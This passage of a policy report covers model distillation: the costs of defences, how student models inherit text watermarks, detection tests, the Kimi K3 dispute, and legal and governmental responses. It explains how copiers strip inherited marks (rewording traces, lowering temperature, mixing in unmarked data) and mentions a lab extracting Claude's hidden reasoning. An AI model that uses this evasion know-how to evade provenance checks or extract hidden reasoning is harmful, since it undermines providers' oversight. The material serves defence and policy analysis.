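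Next, the provider increases the copier's budget until the student trained on defended answers reaches 64%. Suppose that takes 100,000 requests. The copier pays $50,000 instead of $20,000, so the defence costs it an extra $30,000 and delays it by however long the additional requests take.

Now suppose the defence lowers the model's accuracy for honest customers from 90% to 88% and makes its answers 5% longer. If customers pay by length and retry until they get a correct answer, each correct answer costs them

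(0.90 / 0.88) × 1.05 ≈ 1.074

times as much as before. For customers who spend $100 million a month, that is about $7.4 million a month for the same number of correct answers. They may also have to rewrite their software, as some of Anthropic's customers did when it restricted edits to earlier messages.

Few companies would impose that cost on all their customers to make a copier pay $30,000 more. If the company altered answers only for suspicious accounts, and those accounts made up 1% of honest customers' spending, honest customers would lose about $74,000 a month. That might be acceptable if several copiers were active, or if the skill were dangerous enough that briefly delaying its copying mattered. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the API or a better open-weight model came out.

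## Marking outputs and proving that a model was copied

A provider that can't stop every copier can still try to prove afterwards that a rival trained on its answers. It can mark its answers and then look for the mark in the rival's model, or compare the two models directly. Proof could support a lawsuit or sanctions. It would also let outsiders check accusations that now rest mostly on the accuser's private records.

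### How a student inherits a watermark

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Readers can't see it, but anyone with the secret key can test for it. In the best-known design, the provider's server repeats four steps for every token:

1. It combines the last few tokens, often two, with the secret key to produce a number.
2. It uses that number to select part of the vocabulary, say half, as favoured tokens.
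3. It adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every favoured token.
4. It picks the next token from the adjusted scores.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the watermark favours only "grey" and δ is 1, the probability of "grey" rises to about 0.64. After a different pair of words, the list of favoured words changes and "grey" may lose its bonus.

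A student model can learn the pattern without the key. It trains on text in which "grey" follows those words 64% of the time instead of 40%, so it learns to write "grey" too often there. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They had one Llama model write 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The student learned the bias, and its benchmark scores hardly changed.

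The bias appears only after word sequences in the student's training data, because the list of favoured tokens after any other sequence is unrelated to the lists for those sequences. An auditor who scored random text from the student would find very little bias. Sander and colleagues therefore gave the student prompts similar to its training data and counted only tokens that followed sequences found in the teacher's marked text.

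### The test statistic

Suppose an auditor scores N tokens from a suspect model and finds that G of them are favoured. If favoured tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary, then

z = (G − γN) / √(N γ (1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5 and 10,000 tokens, an innocent model would produce about 5,000 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. If the suspect produces 5,300, z is 300 / 50 = 6. The p-value, the probability that an innocent model would score at least this high, is about one in a billion.

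This calculation treats every token as a separate piece of evidence, but a phrase that a model repeats fifty times should count only once. The auditor's prompts can also contain marked text, which a model may quote even if it was never trained on any. When Sander and colleagues counted word sequences that had appeared in the prompts, such a model got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would have looked like overwhelming proof of copying. When they excluded those sequences, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

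The amount of marked training data needed for detection depends on what the auditor has. These are the approximate shares at which Sander and colleagues got p-values below one in 100,000:

| | Auditor has the student's weights | Auditor has only the student's API |
|---|---|---|
| Provider kept the answers the copier used | 1% | 1% |
| Provider doesn't know which answers the copier used | 5% | 10% |

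Copiers who use false accounts and resellers usually leave the provider in the second row.

An auditor also needs to compare the suspect model with models that were not distilled from the marked one. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which tests a watermark for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, included students distilled from an unmarked teacher. The test's false-positive rate on these students was slightly above the intended 1%, so the paper recommends including such students when setting the threshold.

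### Marks designed for distillation

An ordinary watermark gives every favoured token the same bonus, including tokens that a student would almost never write. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, put the bonus where a student is most likely to learn it. Their method adapts antidistillation sampling, but it aims to make the student identifiable rather than less accurate. The change to each token's score is proportional to

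Δ = q × (s − L)

where q is the probability that a small stand-in student gives the token, s is 1 for a favoured token and 0 for any other, and L is the total probability of all favoured tokens. Suppose the stand-in gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and B and C are favoured. L is 0.4, so Δ is −0.24 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.06 for C. B gets three times as large a push as C.

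In Xu and colleagues' most realistic test, the auditor could see only the student's text, and the student came from a different family than the stand-in. The method identified 55% of students without flagging any of 100 unmarked ones, compared with 24% for an ordinary watermark. But at that setting the teacher solved only 67% of school-level maths problems, compared with about 80% at a milder one. They expect providers to use the mark only on requests they already suspect.

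Other watermarks avoid this loss by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged and using the key to generate the random number that decides between words. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID, a Google DeepMind method of this kind, and says it has no practical effect on quality. The mark doesn't hinder a copier's training either. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a similar watermark built to survive distillation. Student models trained on marked answers scored 81.0% in maths, compared with 78.8% for those trained on unmarked answers.

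*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest detector, which comes from Meta. It compares the directions in which different texts would move a model's parameters during training. The auditor has the teacher generate answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys never used for customers. The auditor then calculates how training on each set of answers would change a small, clean model, does the same for the suspect's text, and removes the changes that text from innocent models also produces. If the suspect's text then matches the real key better than every decoy, the p-value is 1/1,000.

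Chang and colleagues tried this on 1,200 student models with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters, all distilled on maths. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the favoured tokens depended on one preceding token, and 45% when they depended on three. The older token-counting test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

A copier can nearly defeat the older test by collecting answers at a low temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more predictable. Halving the temperature cut the older test's detection rate from 26% to 2%, while the new test's rate was still 99%. Copiers can't lower the temperature on Anthropic's recent models because Anthropic fixes it, as described earlier.

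### Rewording, mixing and further training

Chang and colleagues also tested what removes the mark. The table gives the share of students their method detected at a 5% false-positive rate, so a result near 5% is no better than chance. Each rewording row covers only 15 to 20 students.

| What the copier does | Mark depends on one token | Mark depends on three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the answers as they are | 100% | 100% |
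| Applies RL afterwards | 100% | 100% |
| Rewords the answers lightly before training | 100% | 90% |
| Rewords them moderately | 33% | 5% |
| Rewords them heavily | 13% | 0% |
| Fine-tunes the student again on unmarked reasoning | 3% | 6% |

RL makes altered answers less harmful to a student, as an earlier section showed, but it doesn't remove this mark. Rewording the traces does remove it, with no loss of quality for the copier. Students trained on reworded traces scored above 77% on school-level maths, compared with 68% to 69% for students trained on the originals. The second round of fine-tuning used only 1,900 examples. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, had already found that inherited watermarks could be removed completely, including by rewording.

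Mixing marked answers with other data also weakens the mark. With the three-token version, Chang and colleagues detected student models no better than chance when 10% or less of the training traces were marked, and needed about 75% to detect more than nine in ten. The shares in Sander and colleagues' results were much lower, at 5% or 10%, but the two groups tested different watermarks. Sander and colleagues' watermark gives favoured tokens a bonus and depends on the two preceding tokens, while the one Chang and colleagues tested leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and depends on three.

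A fingerprint in the meaning of the answers might need less data. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a student model trained on 1,000 examples, 50 of them maths, showed the teacher's semantic fingerprint in 57 of 100 maths answers but in none of 100 answers to general questions, so an auditor has to test the right subject.

Ordinary watermarks are also weaker in some kinds of text. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the mark, since changing a term can break a program. This makes watermarks less useful for detecting copying, because copiers particularly want coding ability.

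### Tests that need no watermark

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they measure how much better the newer version predicts that teacher's answers:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the newer version

Suppose a model's loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.20 in the earlier version to 0.95 in the newer one, while its loss on teacher B's answers falls from 0.85 to 0.80. A is the more likely teacher, because the loss fell by 0.25 on A's answers and by only 0.05 on B's. The newer version still predicts B's answers better, but perhaps only because they are simply written.

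This method correctly identified the teacher of all 19 students in a controlled experiment. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of seven published models whose developers had disclosed this. But when Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. An outsider trying to identify copies of Claude or GPT would face the same problem.

Identifying the most likely teacher is also easier than showing that a model had a teacher at all. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and set the threshold without examples from it, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

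Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to R1 itself, and OpenAI's o1 ranked near the top of the list of possible teachers. This is weak evidence against DeepSeek's denial. The earlier model in the comparison, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, is much smaller and older, so the score reflects everything DeepSeek changed in between. An open Qwen model also ranked near the top. The researchers call these results preliminary, and one of the researchers works at OpenAI.

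Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train some comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then check which group the suspect model resembles. Their test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, but they tried only one teacher and one family of students. Repeating this for a model with trillions of parameters would be extremely expensive.

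### Weaker signs

People often accuse a model of copying because of something odd in its answers. Shared errors are the most useful of the common signs. Two models may both say that Canberra is Australia's largest city because people make that mistake too, but it is hard to explain by chance why both would invent the same citation with the same page number. A provider can strengthen this evidence by showing that the error appeared in its own model's answers before anyone published it.

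Shared phrases are weaker evidence of copying. Anthropic notes that AI models in general seem to often use the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and overuse the word "quietly". Even a more distinctive habit can mislead. Rawat and colleagues found that o1's unusual characters left a trace in all four student models they trained on its text, but three of Google's Gemma models, which they didn't expect to have learned from o1, also showed a weaker trace.

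A model calling itself Claude is the weakest evidence of copying. Public conversations contain many sentences in which Claude gives its name, and a model can repeat them even if nobody queried Anthropic's API to train it. A careful copier can also remove the name from the data with a simple search, so a model that never says "Claude" may still be a copy.

### The innocent route

Every method so far can show at most that a model learned from another model's text. The developer may not have collected that text through an API. People post AI answers on forums, publish AI-written code and share datasets of AI conversations, so a developer who gathers web pages picks up some of it. A model can also inherit habits through an open-weight model that somebody else distilled.

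A watermark doesn't show whether a developer took the text from the API or from web pages, because marked text keeps its mark when someone posts it online. A very strong signal in one narrow skill would be hard to explain by web pages alone, but the p-value doesn't measure how the text reached the developer.

A provider could use a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects of distillation. If a rival's model carried that key's mark, the rival couldn't have picked it up from text that ordinary customers had posted online. But Anthropic has promised that its watermark can't be traced to a person or organisation, and a separate key for each account would break that promise. One key for all suspected accounts would reveal less, though it would still divide customers into groups.

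### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early the following year. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, a Trump administration technology official, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI stated that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

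The agencies' entry on Moonshot offers little that an outsider can check. It lists 18 model names and four kinds of skill, but not how many Fable answers Moonshot collected, when it collected them or how the agencies know that the answers were used to train K3. Two of the names, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, refer to the same model. Another, gpt-oss-20b, is open-weight, so Moonshot could have distilled it without an API. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, but the list is not evidence about K3.

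The 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot give the accusation some support. However, only one distillation case in Anthropic's September report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) doesn't identify which case it was. It could be Zhipu's abandoned attempt to distill Fable. If so, Anthropic's account contains no case of Moonshot distilling Fable.

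The timing was tight but possible. Fable 5 was still new in June, when researchers were objecting to its hidden limits, and the US government temporarily put it under export controls before K3 came out. At Moonshot's average rate of 250,000 exchanges a day, 30 days would have yielded 7.5 million, which is plenty for fine-tuning near the end of training. But they would probably have come too late to affect much of K3's pretraining.

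Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, which predates the accusation, describes an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, built on two of the company's own designs, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. According to The Next Web, the Chinese government rejected the agencies' claims. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some highlighted K3's technical innovations. The researchers are right that evidence is lacking, but the innovations don't rule out copying, because a model with an original design can still train on copied answers.

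### A test that could settle it

Anthropic's watermark can't help show whether K3 was copied from Fable 5. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits Anthropic to marking text from models launched on or after 2 August 2026, and Fable 5 launched earlier. Anthropic is adding the watermark to older models too, but K3 was already out when it started doing so.

Outsiders could try the method from Rawat and colleagues, ideally using K3's own base model as the earlier version. They would have Fable's answers without its full reasoning, though, which is where that method failed. Anthropic has the reasoning. It also has something better: the exact answers it sent to the accounts it attributes to Moonshot. It could use them in a paired test:

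1. Anthropic selects 10,000 Fable answers that it sent to those accounts before K3's release.
2. Fable answers each prompt again with the same settings, and Anthropic keeps the new answers private.
3. An independent laboratory, which doesn't know which answers Anthropic sent, measures how well K3 predicts each one.
4. The laboratory counts the pairs in which K3 predicts the sent answer better.

If K3 never trained on the sent answers, each answer in a pair is equally likely to win, so the expected count is 5,000. A count of 5,300 would again give a z-score of 6. Training on AI text from the web could hardly explain that result, because general familiarity with Claude's style would help K3 predict both answers equally well.

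Sander and colleagues got p-values around 10⁻³⁰ from a related test without a watermark, when they had both the student's weights and its exact training data. Their student was small and trained on the data three times. K3 is hundreds of times larger and may have trained on each answer only once, so the signal could be much fainter.

A positive result would be strong evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on those answers, whether it collected them itself or bought them from a reseller. A negative result wouldn't rule out distillation, because Moonshot could have reworded the answers or used Claude only to grade K3's own attempts. Anthropic would also have to let the laboratory handle conversations that may contain private data from Moonshot's customers.

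## Using contracts, courts and governments

Even a clear positive result from a test like that wouldn't stop Moonshot from distributing K3. Anthropic would also need a law that covers what Moonshot did and a way to enforce it. Enforcement depends largely on where a copier keeps its money and does business. An American court can reach a US start-up's bank account directly. A foreign laboratory with assets abroad, such as a subsidiary in Singapore, could lose those assets, but one that keeps everything at home can ignore most foreign judgments.

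| Tool | US start-up | Foreign laboratory with assets abroad | Foreign laboratory without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit for breach of contract | Can work | Can work if the provider proves who ran the accounts | Judgment is hard to collect |
| Copyright claim | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Trade-secret claim | Possible over hidden reasoning | Possible over hidden reasoning | Judgment is hard to collect |
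| Computer-access law | Possible over stolen keys or evaded bans | Possible over stolen keys or evaded bans | Criminal charges could limit staff travel |
| US export blacklist | Not meant for domestic companies | Restricts purchases of American technology | Restricts purchases of American technology |
| Blocking sanctions | Not meant for domestic companies | Freeze assets and payments within US reach | Mainly scare off foreign partners |

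### Suing over the terms of service

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have long barred customers from using their services to build competing models. A provider that sues over this has to show that the defendant agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss by doing so.

A provider can easily prove that a start-up agreed to its terms if the start-up opened an account in its own name. If the start-up used thousands of accounts under false names, the provider first has to connect them to it. In some cases the copier may never have agreed to the terms. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, and a contract generally binds only the parties to it. The provider could sue the reseller that recorded the conversations, but the reseller may be hard to find or unable to pay damages. A developer who distils from a copier's open-weight model hasn't agreed to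 the original provider's terms either.

The provider's loss is hard to prove because the copier was a paying customer. Contract law normally compensates the provider for what it lost, not what the copier saved, so the provider would have to show how many sales the student model took from it. A court order against selling the student model could be worth more, but it would come too late if the copier had already released the weights.

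The public accusations of 2026 mostly concern Chinese companies, but American companies distil each other's models too. At the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, cites this as evidence that the practice is common. Domestic rivals are the easiest copiers to sue, but the provider suing them may also have distilled other companies' models.

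Anthropic and OpenAI made their main accusations in blog posts and in letters and memos to Congress, not in lawsuits. A lawsuit would have let the accused companies demand the records behind the accusations, including details of how Anthropic or OpenAI detects copying.

### Copyright

To win a copyright case, a provider would have to show that it owns a protected work and that the copier copied it. Sokhansanj thinks a provider couldn't show both. The software behind a model may be protected, but distillation doesn't copy it. The copier does collect the model's answers, but an AI system can't be their author under US law. TechInformed reports that the US Copyright Office affirmed in January 2025 that protection requires a human author and that writing a prompt isn't enough. It also cites lawyers at Winston & Strawn, who concluded that a laboratory probably holds no copyright in its model's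 outputs, even where it can prove distillation.

Ownership of the outputs would also put American AI companies in an odd position. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that media organisations and artists are suing them for training on copyrighted work. The companies typically reply that such training is fair use, and a copier could make the same argument about their answers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, who accused it of downloading their books in bulk from pirate libraries. These disputes make a new property right in AI text harder to defend, though they would not excuse a copier who broke a contract.

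Patents don't help much either, because distillation doesn't by itself reproduce a patented method. Sokhansanj notes that the leading laboratories haven't claimed that it does.

### Trade secrets

A company alleging trade-secret theft must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that the defendant got it by improper means. Ordinary answers fail the first requirement because anyone with an account can get them.

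A provider might argue that millions of answers together reveal a trade secret, even if no single answer does. *Compulife v. Newman*, a case about life-insurance quotes, gives this argument some support. Anyone could look up a quote online, but the defendant had allegedly scraped enough of them to rebuild a competitively important part of the company's database. A federal appeals court let the trade-secret claim proceed. Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling extends to distillation, because the case also involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code.

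The commentary makes an exception for full reasoning traces, token probabilities and other information that the provider doesn't release. In July 2026 it added that there was no evidence that copiers had obtained such material, but in September Anthropic described how one laboratory got Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. If Anthropic can prove this, it has a much better trade-secret claim than a provider that lost only ordinary answers. Its encryption of the traces would also help show that it made reasonable efforts to keep them secret.

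The trade-secret claim would be weaker against a copier who rebuilds traces from summaries, as Javaheri and colleagues did in their experiments. American trade-secret law generally permits reverse engineering, and the provider chose to return the summaries. Courts have given little guidance on these issues. The plaintiff in one recent lawsuit claimed that jailbreaking a model misappropriated trade secrets, but the parties settled before the court addressed that question.

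Some people want to use trade-secret law against foreign copiers because the Economic Espionage Act allows criminal charges and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act allows sanctions. Sokhansanj warns that if the government defines distillation as trade-secret theft to punish Chinese companies, the definition could spread to lawsuits between American ones. A US start-up accused of distillation would then face a stronger claim than it does now, while a foreign laboratory with no assets outside its home country could still ignore American courts.

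### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. The Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money hadn't broken this law, even though his reason was improper, because his job gave him access to the database.

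A copier who opens an account honestly and then trains a model on the answers is in much the same position, because the provider granted access even though the copier then broke the contract. Using a stolen API key is different. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records.

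Most alleged copying falls between these two cases. A banned company that returns under a false name evades a restriction on access, but it does so through a sign-up page open to almost anybody. Sokhansanj thinks such evasion could break the law and that this is the most promising legal route against mass distillation. A provider hoping to use this route should tell copiers plainly that it has withdrawn their access, and keep a record of the notice.

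That is hard to reconcile with the advice to secretly send suspected copiers worse answers. A provider that does this leaves the account open, and the copier could later argue that it still had permission to use the API.

Criminal charges can affect a laboratory's researchers even if the laboratory has no foreign assets, though they would do little to stop the laboratory itself. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. Prosecutors could charge such researchers, who would then risk arrest if they travelled to a country that extradites to the United States.

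Sokhansanj argues that distillation is not "model theft" because the copier doesn't break into the provider's systems or take the model's weights. Breaking the terms of service isn't theft either, or every misuse of a website would count as theft. Using false identities or stolen credentials to get past the provider's controls may break the law, so Sokhansanj would direct enforcement at that conduct rather than at the training itself.

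Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* takes the opposing view, that this leaves the main problem untouched. It argues that Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from these campaigns and face almost no consequences, and that only the US government can impose consequences serious enough to change that. The argument doesn't depend on distillation being theft, because a government can restrict trade with a foreign company on national-security grounds without proving that the company took anyone's property.

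Sokhansanj and Just Security disagree mainly about how much evidence the government needs before it adopts stronger measures. Sokhansanj accepts that sanctions may have a use, though more as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation, and wants the government to find out first how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities. Just Security concedes that the public record doesn't show how much any one laboratory depends on distillation, but argues that the matter is too urgent to wait.

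### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum called NSTM-4, "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". It commits the administration to four things:

- sharing information with US AI companies about foreign campaigns, including who runs them and how
- helping the companies coordinate their defences
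- developing best practices with industry
- exploring "a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable

The first three steps in the administration's memorandum help companies protect themselves. Only the fourth could penalize those who copy models, and it specifies no penalty. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, argues that the administration should add specific accountability measures and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. The Next Web noted that the memorandum came out three weeks before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, so diplomacy may partly explain its vagueness.

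The memorandum is also more measured than some of the statements around it. Kratsios wrote on X that foreign entities were running campaigns "to steal American AI", according to MeriTalk. But the memorandum states that copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Kratsios has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

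The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. In a June memorandum on military AI, President Trump told defence and intelligence officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" on protecting models from theft or replication, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

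Coordination between companies has been slower because competitors who exchange information can run into antitrust law. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that AI companies were sharing little information about distillation because they didn't know what the law allowed. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges, such as sharing signs of fraudulent account networks, would probably survive a legal challenge. But company lawyers have to assess each case, which slows the exchange.

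Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said their rules shouldn't stop companies from sharing information about attacks, and the next year Congress passed an exemption. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Just Security and Sokhansanj both call for similar protection for sharing information about distillation. This would be the least controversial legal change and would help against all three kinds of copier.

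### The September advisory as policy

The September joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI puts some of the memorandum into practice. Besides the detection and covert alteration described earlier, it asks American AI companies to compare evidence with other model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers.

The advisory's recommendations carry no penalty for companies that ignore them and no obvious protection for companies that follow them. If a provider secretly sends worse answers to an honest customer, the customer could sue for breach of contract or complain of deception, and the government's recommendation might not help the provider's defence.

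The agencies accuse six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. They say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered or paid for the campaigns, and it leaves open how far the United States can hold the Chinese state responsible.

### Bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go furthest. Members of the House introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. As Just Security describes it, the bill would work in four steps:

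1. Within 180 days, the executive branch identifies the foreign entities that have copied American models and the networks that supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
2. It publishes a list of the attackers and reports to Congress, with annual updates for three years.
3. Commerce Department officials and an interagency committee vote on whether to add each attacker to the Entity List, the US export blacklist, together with some of its majority-owned affiliates.
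4. The president may also freeze the attackers' property and block transactions with them.

The public list could be useful even without sanctions, because it would force the government to make specific findings. The September advisory makes inconsistent claims about model names and dates, and a yearly report to Congress would give lawmakers a chance to question such mistakes. The bill would also apply to the resellers. Many of them operate outside China, so their assets may be easier to freeze than those of the laboratories they serve.

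The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill.

In October, two House members, one from each party, announced a milder proposal called the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models develop. Pat Harrigan, one of the sponsors, fears that China is deliberately staying six to twelve months behind and copying American progress for 5 to 10% of the cost. He offered no evidence for those percentages, and voluntary guidance would do little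 to change such a strategy.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. One group of its recommendations is headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that another recommendation would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A purchasing ban can hurt a laboratory with no assets abroad because it restricts the laboratory's American customers. It would also apply to Chinese models whose developers had copied nothing.

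### Listings so far

The United States has acted against several of the accused companies, but apparently not for distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the United States had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October.

| Company | US measure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Entity List, January 2025 | Alleged help with China's military modernisation |
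| Alibaba | List of "Chinese military companies", June 2026 | Alleged military links |
| DeepSeek | Entity List, on hold in June 2026 | Alleged national-security risk |
| Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore | Entity List, November 2026 | Suspected diversion of AI chips |

*US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) reports the Alibaba designation. In November, the Commerce Department added Apex, Alibaba's Singapore unit, to its export blacklist, along with six companies tied to Megaspeed, which investigators suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will fight the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026).

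Zhipu is the closest case to a test of whether putting a company on the Entity List stops it from copying, and the listing doesn't appear to have worked. According to Anthropic, Zhipu ran its campaign against Claude in June and July 2026, when it had been on the list for well over a year. Exporters need a licence to send controlled American technology to a listed company, but proxy resellers using false accounts don't apply for licences. The listing may still have slowed Zhipu in other ways, such as by making chips harder to buy.

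Blocking sanctions would be harsher, since they can cut a company off from payments, hosting and business partners. They deter a copier only if it thinks the government is likely enough to use them. In the earlier example of the large laboratory, copying was worth $178 million more than producing its own data. If sanctions would cost the laboratory $1 billion, they would deter it only if it put the chance of being sanctioned above about 18%.

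The administration has given copiers reason to think sanctions are less likely. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Just Security defends this kind of discretion as leverage, because the president can offer to withhold sanctions if the laboratories stop copying. But a laboratory that doesn't expect sanctions has little reason to accept that offer.

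### Distillation and chip controls

US export controls are meant to slow Chinese AI by limiting access to the most advanced chips. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines them, since a laboratory that can't buy enough chips to develop an ability can copy it from an American model. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company called for tighter controls in July, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

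A rough calculation shows how much of the provider's computing power a copier borrows. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter (a parameter it uses for that token) to write one token. The very large campaign costed earlier produced 604 billion tokens. If the teacher has 200 billion active parameters, which is an assumed figure, the campaign took

2 × 200 billion × 604 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ operations

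Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The campaign comes to about 7% of that. The share of chip time would be higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model, but the borrowed computing is still modest compared with a training run. The copier gains much more from the computing the provider had already used to train the teacher.

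The reply is that a copier still needs its own chips for pretraining, RL and serving customers. Anthropic agrees, and argues for keeping the chip controls because having fewer chips limits both distillation and training. On this view, the controls are still useful, though distillation makes them less effective.

Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows how large the effect is, and points out that DeepSeek built some of China's strongest models although Anthropic had attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it. In September, Anthropic attributed another 12.1 million to DeepSeek, which weakens the example somewhat, but those exchanges date from July 2026 and can't explain the models DeepSeek released earlier. Sokhansanj suggests that a government testing centre at NIST measure whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, and whether developers could get the same abilities by distilling open-weight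 models.

Chip controls may also encourage distillation, because a laboratory short of chips has more reason to get its training data from an American API. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If the rule works, API providers should expect those companies to attempt more distillation.

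### China's response

The Chinese government rejected the September advisory's claims. It had already objected to US trade restrictions in June, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian was asked about the delay in adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. He accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing the list to hold back Chinese companies (Global Times, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, 2026). His answer didn't address whether DeepSeek had copied anything.

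In late July, days after Kratsios accused Moonshot, the state newspaper China Daily carried a warning to Washington about sanctions in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). China could retaliate against sanctions by restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered such a restriction, though the committee treats it as a danger of depending on Chinese technology. American companies that had built products on those models would lose access to new versions but could keep running the weights they had already downloaded.

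## Weighing the effects on open models and on competition

Nobody can take back weights that other people have downloaded. Companies that build on open-weight models value this because no supplier can cut off their access. It also means that a provider whose answers helped to train such a model cannot undo its release.

### Where open developers find their teachers

Developers of open-weight models seldom say which models' answers they trained on. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for developers who also publish their training data and code, such as the Allen Institute.

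The documented cases therefore come mostly from research groups and from companies that distil their own models. The last row of the table describes an allegation.

| Student | Teacher | Did the teacher's owner allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's small R1 models (January 2025) | DeepSeek-R1, open-weight | Yes, DeepSeek made the teacher |
| s1 (early 2025) | A Gemini reasoning model, closed | Arguable |
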